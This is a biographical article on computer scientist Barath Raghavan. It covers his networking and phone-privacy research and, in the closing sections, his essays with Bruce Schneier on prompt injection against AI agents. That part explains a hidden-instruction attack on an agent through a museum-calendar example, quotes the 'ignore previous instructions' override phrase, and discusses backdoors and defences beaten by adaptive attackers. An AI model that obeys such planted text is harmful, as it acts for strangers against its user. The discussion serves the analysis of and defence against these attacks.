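# Barath Raghavan: from computer networks to the security of AI agents

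## Education and early research on networks, 2002 to 2018

Barath Raghavan is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) and a distinguished engineer at Fastly, a company whose network delivers websites to visitors. Most of his early research was on computer networks. Since 2025, his essays with the security expert Bruce Schneier have been mainly about AI agents.

A packet is a small unit of data that a network carries from sender to receiver, and a protocol is a set of rules that machines follow to exchange data over a network. The two most important protocols on the Internet are the Internet Protocol (IP) and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). IP gives machines addresses and moves packets between them, but does not guarantee that the packets arrive. TCP runs on top of IP. It resends lost data and slows the sender when packets are lost, since loss usually means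 a link is crowded. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has tampered with data or its processing. It is one of the three classic aims of security, along with confidentiality and availability. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that takes in a sequence of text units called tokens and produces more of them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools repeatedly to complete a task, acting on what it observes.

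### Degrees, posts and a thesis on cheating

According to his website, Raghavan received a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002 and a doctorate from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), in 2009, then worked in industry and academia for some years before joining USC in 2018. According to The Org, a site that compiles company organisation charts, he worked as a security consultant in 2008 for Counterpane Systems, a firm that Schneier founded. He then became a visiting assistant professor at Williams College in 2009, returned to the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a research institute in Berkeley, in 2010, and took a software engineering job at Google in 2012. For 2013 to 2018 the site lists three posts: senior staff researcher at ICSI, vice-president and chief technology officer of De Novo Group, a non-profit, and head of engineering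 at the start-up Nefeli Networks.

USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, gives ICSI as Raghavan's affiliation for a 2015 talk, which confirms that post. The dates for the other posts come only from The Org, though Raghavan published several papers with Google engineers in 2013.

Raghavan's doctoral thesis, *Toward cheat-proof networking*, starts from the point that IP and TCP are old protocols that were designed for a network of academics. In the thesis, cheating means overusing network resources, and Raghavan studied it in two settings. In one, a provider wants to cap what a customer consumes, wherever the traffic enters the network. He addressed this problem with distributed rate limiting, described below.

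In the other setting every user is greedy. TCP relies on senders to slow down when packets go missing, so a sender who ignores this rule takes bandwidth from everyone else. Decongestion Control, which Raghavan first proposed in 2006 with the UCSD professor Alex Snoeren, lets everybody send as fast as they can. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, divide each link fairly, and senders add redundant data from which a receiver can rebuild lost packets. A user then gains little by breaking the rules, because greed is already the normal behaviour. However, the scheme wastes capacity, since many packets cross part of the network before being dropped. The thesis therefore requires that the scheme perform no worse than TCP and that its widespread use not cause congestion collapse, in which a network is full of traffic but delivers almost none of it.

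### Authenticated source routing

The sender of an Internet packet normally chooses only its destination. The path depends on the networks in between, which advertise routes to one another but withhold some for commercial reasons. Engineers had long proposed source routing, in which the sender names points that the packet must pass through. Internet service providers (ISPs) had little reason to accept such packets, because nothing in them showed who had agreed to the detour or who would pay for it. In *A System for Authenticated Policy-Compliant Routing*, Raghavan and Snoeren (2004) presented Platypus, a design that supplied this proof.

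Their main example has three parties, A, B and C, each with a different ISP. A wants to reach B, but a link on the default path has failed. A could send its packets through C's computer, but that would use C's bandwidth in both directions. It would be better for C's ISP to redirect the packets toward B from inside its own network. C is a customer of that ISP and is willing to pay for the forwarding, so the ISP only needs evidence of C's consent.

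The evidence rests on a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right value. Platypus applies the code twice:

1. C's ISP writes a capability, *c*, which names a waypoint (the router to pass through) and the party who will pay, here C. From *c* and the router's own key *k* it computes a secret, *s* = MAC(*k*, *c*), and sends *s* to C privately.
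2. C hands *c* and *s* to A.
3. For each packet *P*, A computes a stamp, *b* = MAC(*s*, *P*), over the parts of the packet that stay the same in transit. A attaches *c* and *b* to the packet.
4. The router recomputes *s* from *k* and *c*, and then *b* from *s* and *P*. If the result matches the stamp, the router forwards the packet and charges C. Otherwise it discards the packet.

An eavesdropper sees *c* and *b* but never *s*, and a stamp copied onto a different packet fails the check. If someone changes the payer's name in *c*, the router computes a different *s*, so the check fails too. The router needs only one key, no matter how many customers the ISP has. Secrets expire, perhaps every hour, so C can stop paying for A without anyone reconfiguring a router. C can also revoke a stolen secret before it expires.

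All this arithmetic has to happen for every packet, and Raghavan and Snoeren measured how much it slowed forwarding. An ordinary server of the time checked and forwarded about 767,000 of the smallest packets per second, slightly fewer than Linux forwarded without checks. The check added less than two microseconds of delay in the worst case. They also studied how many waypoints an ISP would have to offer. Over six days in January 2004, they measured delays from five sites in North America, Europe and Asia to thousands of router interfaces at four large ISPs, then grouped the interfaces into clusters. A fairly small number of clusters gave delays close to those through the single best router. This result supported a gradual roll-out, although they tested only delay.

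The design had gaps. An attacker could record a stamped packet and resend it, using up C's allowance. The proposed remedy was for routers to remember recent packets and count each only once. Home routers that rewrite port numbers would invalidate the stamp on any packet stamped behind them. The commercial side was harder, since Platypus relied on ISPs having already negotiated who could route traffic through whom.

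Platypus also complicated billing. An ISP can safely charge a flat rate because a customer's access line limits how much the customer can send. With Platypus, C's friends could inject traffic at many routers at once without using C's line, so the ISP would need a single limit that applied across all those routers. In a footnote, Raghavan and Snoeren wrote that they knew of no mechanism for this and were trying to design one.

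### Distributed rate limiting

By 2007 cloud computing had made the same problem more pressing. In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) considered a provider with ten data centres that wants to hold one customer to 100 megabits per second (Mb/s). If each centre enforces the full limit, the customer can reach 1,000 Mb/s. If each enforces a tenth of it, a customer whose traffic all arrives at one centre gets only 10 Mb/s after paying for 100. They wanted the ten limiters to behave like a single limiter handling all the traffic.

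Each limiter repeats three steps, many times a second in most of the tests. First, it measures the traffic arriving locally and smooths out brief bursts. It then sends the figure to a few other limiters picked at random, which pass updates on in turn. This gossip takes far fewer messages than if every limiter contacted every other. Finally, the limiter adds up the demand across all sites and calculates how much of its own traffic to let through.

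The simpler of the two designs, global random drop, makes that last decision with one formula. When total demand exceeds the limit, every site drops each packet with probability

(demand − limit) / demand.

Suppose two sites share a limit of 10 Mb/s, and traffic arrives at 8 Mb/s at one and 4 Mb/s at the other. Total demand is 12 Mb/s, so each site drops packets with probability (12 − 10) / 12, or one sixth. The busier site lets through about 6.67 Mb/s and the quieter one about 3.33 Mb/s, for a total of 10 Mb/s. A fixed split of 5 Mb/s each would have let through 5 Mb/s and 4 Mb/s, leaving 1 Mb/s unused while the busier site dropped traffic.

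Real traffic does not stay constant like this, because TCP senders slow down as soon as they lose packets. A site with one TCP connection and a site with ten can then have the same arrival rate, although a single shared limiter would give the ten connections roughly ten times as much. The other design, flow proportional share, therefore estimates the number of connections at each site by dividing the site's current limit by the speed of its fastest connection. If two sites start with 5 Mb/s each and have three and seven equal connections, their weights are 3 and 7, and the next round sets their limits to 3 and 7 Mb/s. A connection slowed by a link elsewhere counts as only a fraction of a connection, in proportion to its speed.

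Raghavan and colleagues ran that three-and-seven test on two limiters with a shared limit of 10 Mb/s. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which equals 1 when all connections get the same rate. An early design, in which each site imitated the central limiter packet by packet, scored about 0.7, the same as if seven of the ten connections split the bandwidth equally and three got nothing. Global random drop scored close to 1, higher than a real central limiter, and flow proportional share scored about the same as the central limiter.

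The two designs differed in how often they needed updates. Global random drop worked with updates every 50 milliseconds but became erratic at 500, while flow proportional share stayed steady at 500. In a larger trial, flow proportional share held 490 limiters to a combined 50 Mb/s, with each limiter using 23 kilobits per second for messages. Raghavan and his coauthors considered that rate modest, but across all the limiters it comes to about 11 Mb/s of messages to police 50 Mb/s of traffic, so a system of that size would make more sense with a larger limit to enforce. They proved that flow proportional share stays at the right division once it gets there, and left open whether it always gets there. Under any design, a limiter can react to a change elsewhere only after information about it arrives.

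The paper won the best student paper award at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, according to the UCSD Jacobs School of Engineering (2007). Torre, Chang and Wang later rebuilt both designs as a student exercise at Stanford to repeat the main experiments, and described the work in *Distributed Rate Limiter*.

### TCP Fast Open

At ICSI, Raghavan worked with Google engineers on the delay before a TCP connection carries any data. To open a connection, the client (a browser, say) sends a short packet called a SYN, the server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client then sends its request. The exchange of SYN and SYN-ACK, called the handshake, takes one round trip, and the request and reply take another, so the handshake can account for half the wait for a small item on a web page. In *TCP Fast Open*, Radhakrishnan, Cheng and colleagues (2011) sampled a few billion requests to Google's servers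 in June 2011 and found that the handshake took 8 to 28 per cent of the time of a first request on most services. Browsers can reuse an open connection, but a third of the requests in the paper's Chrome data still needed a new one.

Putting the request inside the SYN would save a round trip but make abuse easier. Anyone can put a false return address on a packet, so an attacker could send a server many small requests that appeared to come from a victim. The server would process them and flood the victim with replies. The ordinary handshake prevents this because a client that gives a false address never receives the SYN-ACK and cannot continue.

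TCP Fast Open moves the address check to an earlier visit. The first time a client connects, it goes through the normal greeting and asks for a cookie. The server makes the cookie by encrypting the client's IP address with a secret key. On later visits, the client sends the SYN, the cookie and the request together. The server recomputes the cookie from the return address, and if the two match, it starts processing the request and can reply at once. If they differ, it ignores the request and continues with the normal greeting. Each connection after the first saves one round trip, so a short exchange takes one instead of two. As in Platypus, the server stores one secret and keeps no record of individual clients.

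To measure the gain, Radhakrishnan and colleagues recorded four web pages and replayed them to a modified Chrome browser over a simulated home connection.

| Page | Load time with a 20 ms round trip | Load time with a 200 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon home page | 1.54 s to 1.48 s (4%) | 4.10 s to 3.66 s (11%) |
| New York Times home page | 3.70 s to 3.56 s (4%) | 6.73 s to 5.55 s (18%) |
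| Wall Street Journal home page | 5.74 s to 5.48 s (5%) | 9.46 s to 8.47 s (11%) |
| Wikipedia article on TCP | 2.10 s to 1.95 s (7%) | 5.15 s to 3.03 s (41%) |

The saving on a page can exceed one round trip because a page opens many connections, some of them only after others have finished. Simple pages gained most because the browser had little to process and spent its time waiting for the network. The test conditions favored the method because the browser always held a valid cookie, as if the user had visited every server before. In a separate test, a server handling one small request after another went from 2,876 to 3,549 requests per second.

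Raghavan and his co-authors acknowledged one weakness in the method. The network sometimes duplicates a packet, and a duplicate SYN that carries a request can make the server act on it twice. This is harmless when someone reads a page but matters for a payment, so they restricted the method to applications that tolerate repeats. They also cited a study in which 6 per cent of the Internet paths tested dropped any SYN that contained data. When that happens, the client tries again with an ordinary handshake.

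Google's engineers contributed the code for TCP Fast Open to Linux, as LWN, a news site about Linux development, reported. Cheng, Chu and colleagues then described the protocol in *TCP Fast Open* (2014), an experimental specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards. Raghavan was not an author of that document. Microsoft enabled the feature in its Edge browser but soon turned it off by default because, as Petri's *TCP Fast Open* explained, some older firewalls and routers dropped the unusual packets. Mozilla withdrew it from Firefox after researchers reported privacy problems with the protocol. QUIC, a newer protocol that does TCP's job for many websites, now offers the same saving by letting a client send data in its first packets to a server it already knows, as ma.ttias.be's *QUIC and HTTP/3 in 2026* (2026) describes.

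### Rural networks and Computing within Limits

While at ICSI, Raghavan also worked on small wireless ISPs, which serve rural customers by radio where cables cost too much. Benefunder's *Computer science with an environmentally conscious lens*, a profile from that time, describes a project to bring these ISPs software-defined networking, in which central software controls the network's devices so that they don't have to be set up individually by hand. Raghavan's list of papers on the subject includes *The Challenges of Scaling WISPs*, the best paper at a 2015 conference on computing for development, and a 2018 paper on Zyxt, a planning tool for rural operators. A related project, Rangzen, let people spread messages anonymously from phone to phone when a government had shut the network down.

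Raghavan also studied what computing should look like if energy and materials become scarce. In 2011 he and Justin Ma estimated the energy use of the whole Internet, and in 2012 he and other colleagues sketched an Internet that could run on intermittent renewable power. He and the Swedish researcher Daniel Pargman wrote the introduction to the first workshop on Computing within Limits (LIMITS) in 2015, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists Raghavan as a co-editor of the 2016 proceedings. LIMITS researchers take ecological and economic limits as a starting point for design, whereas most computing researchers assume that resources will keep growing.

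Raghavan's own paper at the first workshop was *Abstraction, Indirection, and Sevareid's Law*. Abstraction hides the workings of a system behind a simpler surface, and indirection puts an intermediary between its parts so that one can change without the others. Programmers use both whenever a system becomes hard to manage. Sevareid's Law comes from the American journalist Eric Sevareid, who held that the chief cause of problems is solutions. Applied to computing, it means that a new layer solves a visible problem but adds dependencies that few people notice until something fails. For example, the firewalls that hindered TCP Fast Open each solved a security problem, but together they made TCP difficult to improve. As a remedy, Raghavan proposed making computing systems more structurally diverse and more sustainable.

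It is harder to say which layers to do without. Software-defined networking is itself an added layer, and Raghavan's group wanted it for rural ISPs because it would spare them work they lacked the resources to do. Two later papers gave partial answers. In *Refactoring Society*, presented at LIMITS in 2016, Raghavan and Pargman looked for ways to reduce the complexity of technology and social institutions together. In a 2017 paper for a conference on human-computer interaction, they proposed removing intermediaries as a way to achieve sustainability. In October 2018, the year Raghavan moved to USC, seven of the workshop's regular contributors set out the programme for a general computing audience in *Computing within Limits*.

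## USC, private phone service and the first essays with Bruce Schneier, 2018 to early 2025

Raghavan joined USC's computer science faculty in 2018 and co-leads its Networked Systems Lab. The 2025 entries in the lab's *Publications* range from three-dimensional video calls to a system that keeps data-centre clocks within ten nanoseconds of one another. In 2021 he and Jennifer Switzer proposed "information batteries", which store surplus renewable energy by using it to compute results that somebody will need later. With other colleagues he has worked on software that finds ambiguities in the specifications of Internet protocols, on locating wildfires with cheap crowdsourced devices, and on firebreaks that also produce food.

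Raghavan is probably now an associate professor, though only The Org gives him that rank. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, called him an assistant professor in August 2021. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls him "a professor of computer science", but that phrase may not refer to a rank. Protocol Labs Research also used it in *ResNetLab welcomes Barath Raghavan as a research advisor* (2021), five months before USC described him as an assistant professor.

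It is also unclear when Raghavan joined Fastly. The company lists his fields there as AI, machine learning, privacy, security and "edge" protocols, which run on servers close to users, but gives no starting date. He probably joined after November 2022, when a paper listed his affiliations as USC and his own start-up, INVISV. He held the post by October 2025.

### How a phone network ties identity to location

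INVISV grew out of Pretty Good Phone Privacy (PGPP), a design for a mobile phone service whose operator does not know where individual customers are. Raghavan developed PGPP with Paul Schmitt, then at Princeton. Raghavan had worked on a related problem as a doctoral student, when he and three colleagues proposed that ISPs anonymise their customers' IP addresses by default.

A SIM card normally holds a permanent number that no other SIM shares, called the SUPI in 5G standards and the IMSI in older ones. When a phone connects, it sends this number to the network, which looks it up in a subscriber database to check that the phone is entitled to service. The network then gives the phone a temporary number and an IP address.

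The network must also track roughly where each phone is to deliver calls. It groups neighbouring base stations into tracking areas and records which area each phone was last in. When a call or message arrives for an idle phone, all the base stations in that area broadcast a page, a short message telling the phone to respond. Because the permanent number is also linked to a customer's billing account, the network's records show where a particular person has been. Schmitt and Raghavan (2021) pointed out in *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* that carriers had been selling and leaking such data on hundreds of millions of people, apparently legally.

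Outsiders can collect the numbers too. An IMSI catcher is a fake base station that gets nearby phones to connect and identify themselves, but passive listening can also work. In an earlier version of the paper, Schmitt and Raghavan (2020) analysed radio traffic that their team had recorded over several days in 2015, in an area with about 80,000 residents. Networks are supposed to use mostly temporary numbers once a phone is connected, but 6.6 per cent of the 588,921 recorded pages contained a permanent number, exposing 11,873 different SIMs. The recordings placed one user near five different base stations over two days.

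5G phones encrypt the permanent number before sending it, which defeats this kind of eavesdropping. But the carrier can still decrypt the number, and 5G's smaller cells let the carrier locate each phone more precisely.

### Separating billing from connection

A phone network has to check that someone has paid and send data to the right place, but neither task requires a name. Schmitt and Raghavan designed PGPP for a mobile virtual network operator (MVNO), a company that sells phone service over another company's towers. Some MVNOs run their own software for admitting phones and routing their traffic, so they could adopt PGPP without changes to the towers.

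The MVNO gives all its customers SIMs with the same permanent number, so the number now shows only that a phone has a valid SIM. The network still issues each phone its own temporary number so that data reaches the right phone.

The MVNO then needs another way to check that a customer has paid. PGPP uses tokens, each good for a fixed period such as an hour, and a blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1983. It lets someone sign a message without seeing it. In PGPP it works as follows:

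1. At the start of the month, the billing system creates a separate pair of keys for each hour. It publishes the public key, the numbers *n* and *e*, and keeps the private key, *d*.
2. For each hour, the phone makes a token from the hour's number and a long random value, and computes a hash of it, *h*, which serves as the token's fingerprint. It then picks another random number, *b*, and calculates *h* × *b*^*e* (mod *n*). The result hides *h* from anyone who does not know *b*.
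3. The customer pays the bill, by credit card for example, and the phone sends in the hidden values. The billing system signs each one by raising it to the power *d*. Because (*h* × *b*^*e*)^*d* = *h*^*d* × *b* (mod *n*), the phone can divide out *b*. It is left with *h*^*d*, a valid signature on a token that the billing system has never seen.
4. During the hour in question, the phone sends the token and its signature to a gateway between the mobile network and the Internet. The gateway checks the signature and begins forwarding the phone's traffic.

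The billing system records who bought tokens, but it cannot match a token at the gateway to any buyer. The gateway keeps a list of used tokens, so it can detect sharing if two phones present the same one. Group signatures, an older method of proving membership without giving a name, cannot detect this. Schmitt and Raghavan measured 31 microseconds to check a signature on one processor core, which they estimated was fast enough to serve tens of millions of users. One drawback is that customers have to pay in advance, since billing them afterwards would require a record of what each had used.

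Tokens do not stop a stranger from calling a victim's phone and listening for the page, which reveals the phone's tracking area. To make this attack less useful, PGPP gives each phone its own random list of up to 16 neighbouring areas and pages it in all of them. Phone standards already included such lists, but operators normally compute them in advance instead of making a new one for each phone.

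### What the evaluation measured

Schmitt and Raghavan simulated an hour of phone use in Los Angeles County, using the locations of 22,437 AT&T base stations. Their 50,000 simulated customers, half on foot and half in cars, travelled between randomly chosen post offices. The measure of anonymity was

log *S* / log *N*,

where *N* is the total number of possibilities and *S* is the number that an attacker cannot rule out. An ordinary network scores 0, because a unique number leaves only one possibility.

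An eavesdropper at a single base station would find an average of 223 PGPP customers with identical numbers, which gives a score of log 223 / log 50,000, or 0.50. The logarithm makes this sound better than it is, since the eavesdropper has ruled out more than 99.5 per cent of the customers. For a carrier that can see the whole network, Schmitt and Raghavan counted base stations instead of people. With lists of eight tracking areas, the score was 0.748, which means the phone might be at any of about 1,800 stations.

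They also measured how large an area a stranger would have to search after triggering a page.

| Setup | Median area paged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 378 km² |
| PGPP, lists of 8 tracking areas | 5,877 km² |
| PGPP, lists of 16 tracking areas | 9,585 km² |
| PGPP, lists of 16, with the county redrawn into 500 smaller areas | 4,891 km² |

Longer lists mean more pages, and a base station can send only a limited number per second. AT&T divided the county into 113 tracking areas. Dividing it into 500 smaller areas brought the load back to about the ordinary level, while the area to search was still nearly 13 times larger than usual. The area figures are somewhat too high, because each area is measured as a box around all the stations that sent the page, which can include ground that no station covers.

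In the lab, Schmitt and Raghavan connected four ordinary phones to a software version of the network. Identical SIM numbers caused one difficulty. A SIM and the network each keep a count of successful connections as part of proving their identity to each other. When many SIMs share a number, the counts no longer match and the phone has to resynchronise. When 100 simulated phones connected at once, the first usually took about 200 milliseconds and all of them got through within 1.1 seconds. Many more phones would connect at once on a real network, so Schmitt and Raghavan proposed dividing them among more authentication servers.

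### What tracking remains possible

PGPP's main purpose was to prevent the bulk collection of location records. Schmitt and Raghavan assumed that the MVNO itself would not try to defeat the system. They offered no defence against an attacker who can see the whole network and actively probe for one phone, and did not expect PGPP to protect someone the FBI or the National Security Agency had singled out. Apps can still report a phone's location, and emergency calls still reveal it. Each handset also has a serial number, the IMEI, which can identify it even when the SIM does not. Software can change this number on many phones, but the rules on doing so vary from place to place.

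Schneier described the design in *Cell Phone Location Privacy*, a January 2021 post on his blog, Schneier on Security, and some readers expressed doubts in the comments. Clive Robinson argued that most people sleep in the same bed every night and sit at the same desk most working days, so their movements can identify them even under a temporary number. David Leppik noted that the only customer of such a service in a neighbourhood would be easy to single out.

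Leppik's point follows from the paper's formula, in which the score rises with the number of customers nearby. The simulation could not test Robinson's objection because it covered only one hour and its customers moved at random between post offices, with no homes or workplaces that could identify them. Changing the temporary numbers often would make a phone harder to follow, but someone who could link the numbers over several days would have a strong clue to who owned it.

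### The decoupling principle

Decoupling means designing a system so that no single party learns both who a user is and what the user does. *The Decoupling Principle* (Schmitt, Iyengar and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a simple test. A system passes if no one but the user has access to both the user's sensitive identity and the user's sensitive data. In PGPP, the billing side knows the customer's name but not their movements, and the mobile network sees a phone move without knowing whose it is.

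Relay, an Android service from INVISV, applied the same principle to web browsing. The phone sends its traffic through a server run by INVISV and then one run by Fastly, which contacts the website. Encryption hides the request from INVISV, and Fastly sees the connection coming from INVISV rather than from the user. INVISV's *The Decoupling Principle* compares this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends everything through one company.

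| Party | Knows the user's IP address | Knows which site the user visits |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes |
| INVISV's server | Yes | No |
| Fastly's server | No | Yes |
| Website | No | Yes |
| VPN company, if the user has a VPN instead | Yes | Yes |

A VPN can hide browsing from an Internet provider, but the user must then trust the VPN company with the same information. Relay splits that information between two companies, so a break-in at either one would expose only half of it.

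This protection fails if INVISV and Fastly share what they know, or if a government forces both to do so. Someone who can watch the traffic on both sides may also be able to match it by size and timing. Adding more servers makes both attacks harder but slows the connection. Some services need the information that decoupling hides. Video companies, for example, use IP addresses to work out which country's licensing rules apply. Apple's Private Relay, which has a similar design, therefore lets websites learn a user's approximate location. Schmitt and colleagues accepted that such a system cannot prevent every violation of privacy, but argued that it makes a violation require a deliberate act, such as collusion or a government order, which people can then contest in court or in public.

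They acknowledged that the principle was old, tracing it to Chaum's work in the 1980s, but wrote that nobody had clearly articulated it before. Alan Yoder, commenting on the Schneier on Security post *The Decoupling Principle* (2022), objected to that claim and complained that the post did not mention how hard decoupling is to do well. But he welcomed the restatement, because he thought engineers had not understood the idea well. Internet standards writers took it up soon afterwards. *Partitioning for Privacy* (2023), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, called the idea "privacy partitioning" and mentioned "decoupling principle" as an alternative name. It also warned that a complete separation of identity from data is difficult to guarantee. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of Internet standards, published the final version as *Partitioning as an Architecture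 for Privacy* (2024), by Kühlewind, Pauly and Christopher Wood, who was also one of Raghavan's co-authors on the 2022 paper.

### INVISV

Schmitt and Raghavan founded INVISV with technology that came from Princeton and USC, according to the company's *About Us* page. The Org dates Raghavan's role as co-founder to 2020. According to Motherboard, the pair released a test version of PGPP under the INVISV name in 2022, the year after the paper appeared.

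In April 2024 the Vivaldi web browser added a version of INVISV's relay called Privacy Guard. INVISV (2024) offered a free one-month trial, and Fastly again ran the second server. Less than two months later, INVISV's *PGPP and Relay Shutdown* (2024) announced that the company's own two subscription services would close by mid-June because of "technical issues outside of our control", which it did not explain. Subscribers got partial refunds, and the founders hoped to offer both services again as part of larger products.

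The notice did not mention Privacy Guard. In July 2026 INVISV still listed it on its website, along with PGPP and Booth, a video-calling service that hides from the provider who is talking to whom. The site is weak evidence that any of them was running, since it advertised PGPP two years after the subscriptions ended and its only news item was the shutdown.

### The first essays with Schneier

Schneier has written 14 books and is a lecturer in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. More than 250,000 people read his blog and his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, according to a biography published by MIT.

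There is no public account of how Raghavan and Schneier began working together. Schneier's post about PGPP appeared two months before their earliest known joint essay, so the phone research may have brought them together, but it is unclear from the post whether they already knew each other. The consulting job at Counterpane that The Org lists would be a much earlier connection, but no other source confirms it.

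Raghavan's website lists ten joint essays up to January 2025:

| Date | Essay | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Bitcoin's Greatest Feature Is Also Its Existential Threat* | Wired |
| February 2023 | *Banning TikTok* | Foreign Policy |
| 2023 | *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* | Wired |
| June 2023 | *The AI Dividend* | Politico |
| December 2023 | *The Decoupling Principle and the Future of Security and Privacy* | IEEE Spectrum |
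| January 2024 | *CFPB's proposed data rules would improve security, privacy and competition* | Cyberscoop |
| May 2024 | *Seeing Like a Data Structure* | Belfer Center, Harvard |
| June 2024 | *How Online Privacy is Like Fish* | IEEE Spectrum |
| July 2024 | *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* | Lawfare |
| January 2025 | *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* | IEEE Spectrum |

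The Bitcoin essay came out nearly two years before the other nine, which appeared within two years of each other. Most of the essays were for general or policy readers rather than network engineers. AI first became a subject of the essays in 2023, with those on email scams and the AI Dividend. Raghavan and Schneier also published a Q&A and policy notes to go with the AI Dividend essay.

The December 2023 essay, also published as *A Bold New Plan for Preserving Online Privacy and Security*, has the most direct link to Raghavan's research. In it, Raghavan and Schneier (2023) applied decoupling to cloud computing, in which people store and process data on a provider's machines. They described the cloud as "someone else's computer". They wrote that people use dozens of cloud services, some without realising it, and now depend on the providers for their security and privacy. PGPP had dealt with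 the same kind of dependence on phone companies.

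## Essays on attacks against AI agents, 2025 to January 2026

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that an AI model reads as data, and the model follows it. The attack is most dangerous against agents, because they can send emails, change files and spend money. Raghavan and Schneier wrote two essays on the problem. Schneier posted the first, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, on his blog on 20 October 2025, and it appeared in the November/December issue of IEEE Security & Privacy. The second appeared in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026.

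### Boyd's loop and AI agents

John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeating loop of four stages: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act (OODA). A pilot who completes the loop faster than an opponent is "inside" the opponent's loop, and the opponent is reacting to outdated information.

An AI agent runs a similar loop, but Raghavan and Schneier (2025) pointed out that its observations are much less trustworthy. An enemy had to use physical means to jam a radar or hide from it, whereas anyone can put a false sentence on a web page. An attacker who supplies an agent's observations does not need to be faster than the agent. Raghavan and Schneier listed risks at every stage of the loop.

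| Stage | Risks |
|---|---|
| Observe | Inputs altered to fool the model, planted instructions, false sensor readings |
| Orient | Poisoned training data, manipulated context, hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off |
| Decide | Tampering during later training, models that learn to score well instead of doing the task, wrong goals |
| Act | Manipulated output, confusion between tools, hijacked actions |

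Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a museum's opening hours and put a visit in the calendar. The museum's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to title the entry "Buy a season ticket". When the agent observes the page, the hidden instruction enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. When it orients, nothing in that sequence shows that the instruction came from a stranger. The model then decides that the title is part of the job, and the calendar tool acts on a request that looks normal. The next time the agent reads the calendar, the planted title looks like a reminder the user wrote.

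The page could also mislead the agent without containing any instructions, by giving the wrong opening hours. For this reason, Raghavan and Schneier wrote that preventing models from hallucinating, or making things up, would not be enough, because an agent that reads its inputs accurately can still be wrong about everything if those inputs are false.

### Four claims of differing strength

The essay's best-supported claim is that LLMs have no way to mark which tokens carry authority. Raghavan and Schneier credited this point to the blogger Simon Willison, who in 2022 identified prompt injection as a flaw in the architecture and not just in the filters. They supported it by examining the usual remedies. If a developer fences off untrusted text with special markers, the attacker can include the markers too. If some instructions outrank others, the attacker can claim the higher rank. If a second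 model checks the first, the attacker can target that model as well. They concluded that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". They were right to hedge, because the failure of three remedies does not prove that every remedy must fail.

Raghavan and Schneier also claimed that compromises persist. An attacker could plant text on the web, wait for a developer to train a model on it, and trigger the resulting hidden behaviour years later. Within a conversation, an injected instruction enters the history, and a summary of the history may carry it forward. Clearing the memory removes the instruction, but also everything useful. They compared this to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on how a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, could pass a back door to later versions of itself. They explained how memory spreads an attack, but only asserted that later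 training preserves back doors, citing no experiment.

The best-known claim in these essays is a trilemma, that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent is slow because it checks everything and AI cannot be trusted to check. A secure and fast agent has deliberately limited abilities. Raghavan and Schneier asserted this in a few sentences, without defining the three terms or saying how much of one an agent must give up to gain another.

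Finally, they argued that integrity must be part of an AI system's architecture and cannot be added afterwards. They drew on Schneier's column "The Age of Integrity", published in the same magazine earlier in 2025. In their account, engineers protected availability by keeping copies and confidentiality by encrypting data, and must now protect integrity as well. For AI they wanted "semantic integrity", which would cover a model's interpretation of data as well as the data itself. They offered no design for it and left open whether current architectures allow it.

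This argument's claim that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations" was too strong. A Nonny Bunny, a reader of Schneier on Security, replied that people rely on shops and hospitals even though unreliable humans run them. Raghavan's own field has another counterexample, since TCP delivers data reliably over IP, which loses packets. However, a crowded link does not study TCP and adapt to defeat it, as an attacker would.

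### The drive-through worker

The January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* opens with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses. Raghavan and Schneier ask what defenses the worker has that an LLM lacks.

Raghavan and Schneier described three layers of human defence. People have instincts about what is normal and what is risky, especially when an action is hard to undo. They learn whom to trust through repeated dealings. Workplaces add procedures, approvals and a manager to ask. These defences help a worker weigh what is happening, who is asking and what the job allows, and stop when something feels wrong, a habit Raghavan and Schneier called an interruption reflex. The defences can fail, as they did when a caller posing as a police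 officer talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees.

An LLM receives all this context as text. A chatbot asked whether a restaurant worker should give a customer the money will answer no, but it cannot reliably tell whether it is running a real till or answering a hypothetical question. Raghavan and Schneier added that training rewards models for answering instead of admitting ignorance, for pleasing the user, and for handling average cases well, while security depends on handling extreme cases.

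They proposed a modest practical remedy, in which a drive-through agent would learn only the language of ordering food and pass everything else to a manager. They called the missing interruption reflex an engineering deficiency, which suggests that someone could build one. They also mentioned the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that models will improve once they have physical bodies and "world models", but endorsed it only with a "perhaps".

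The essay is inconsistent about how hard the problem is. It calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but also says nobody knows whether an LLM could be immune while taking commands and untrusted text through the same channel. The trilemma was stated without qualification in October, but here it is something "we are probably faced with". The essay also counts it as prompt injection when a user gets weapon instructions from a chatbot by asking for a story. Researchers such as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call that a jailbreak, because the user is attacking the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider attacks the user. Separating the user's words from everyone else's can help against an outsider but not against a hostile user.

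### Defences that separate instructions from data

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence. Attack success rates against most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.
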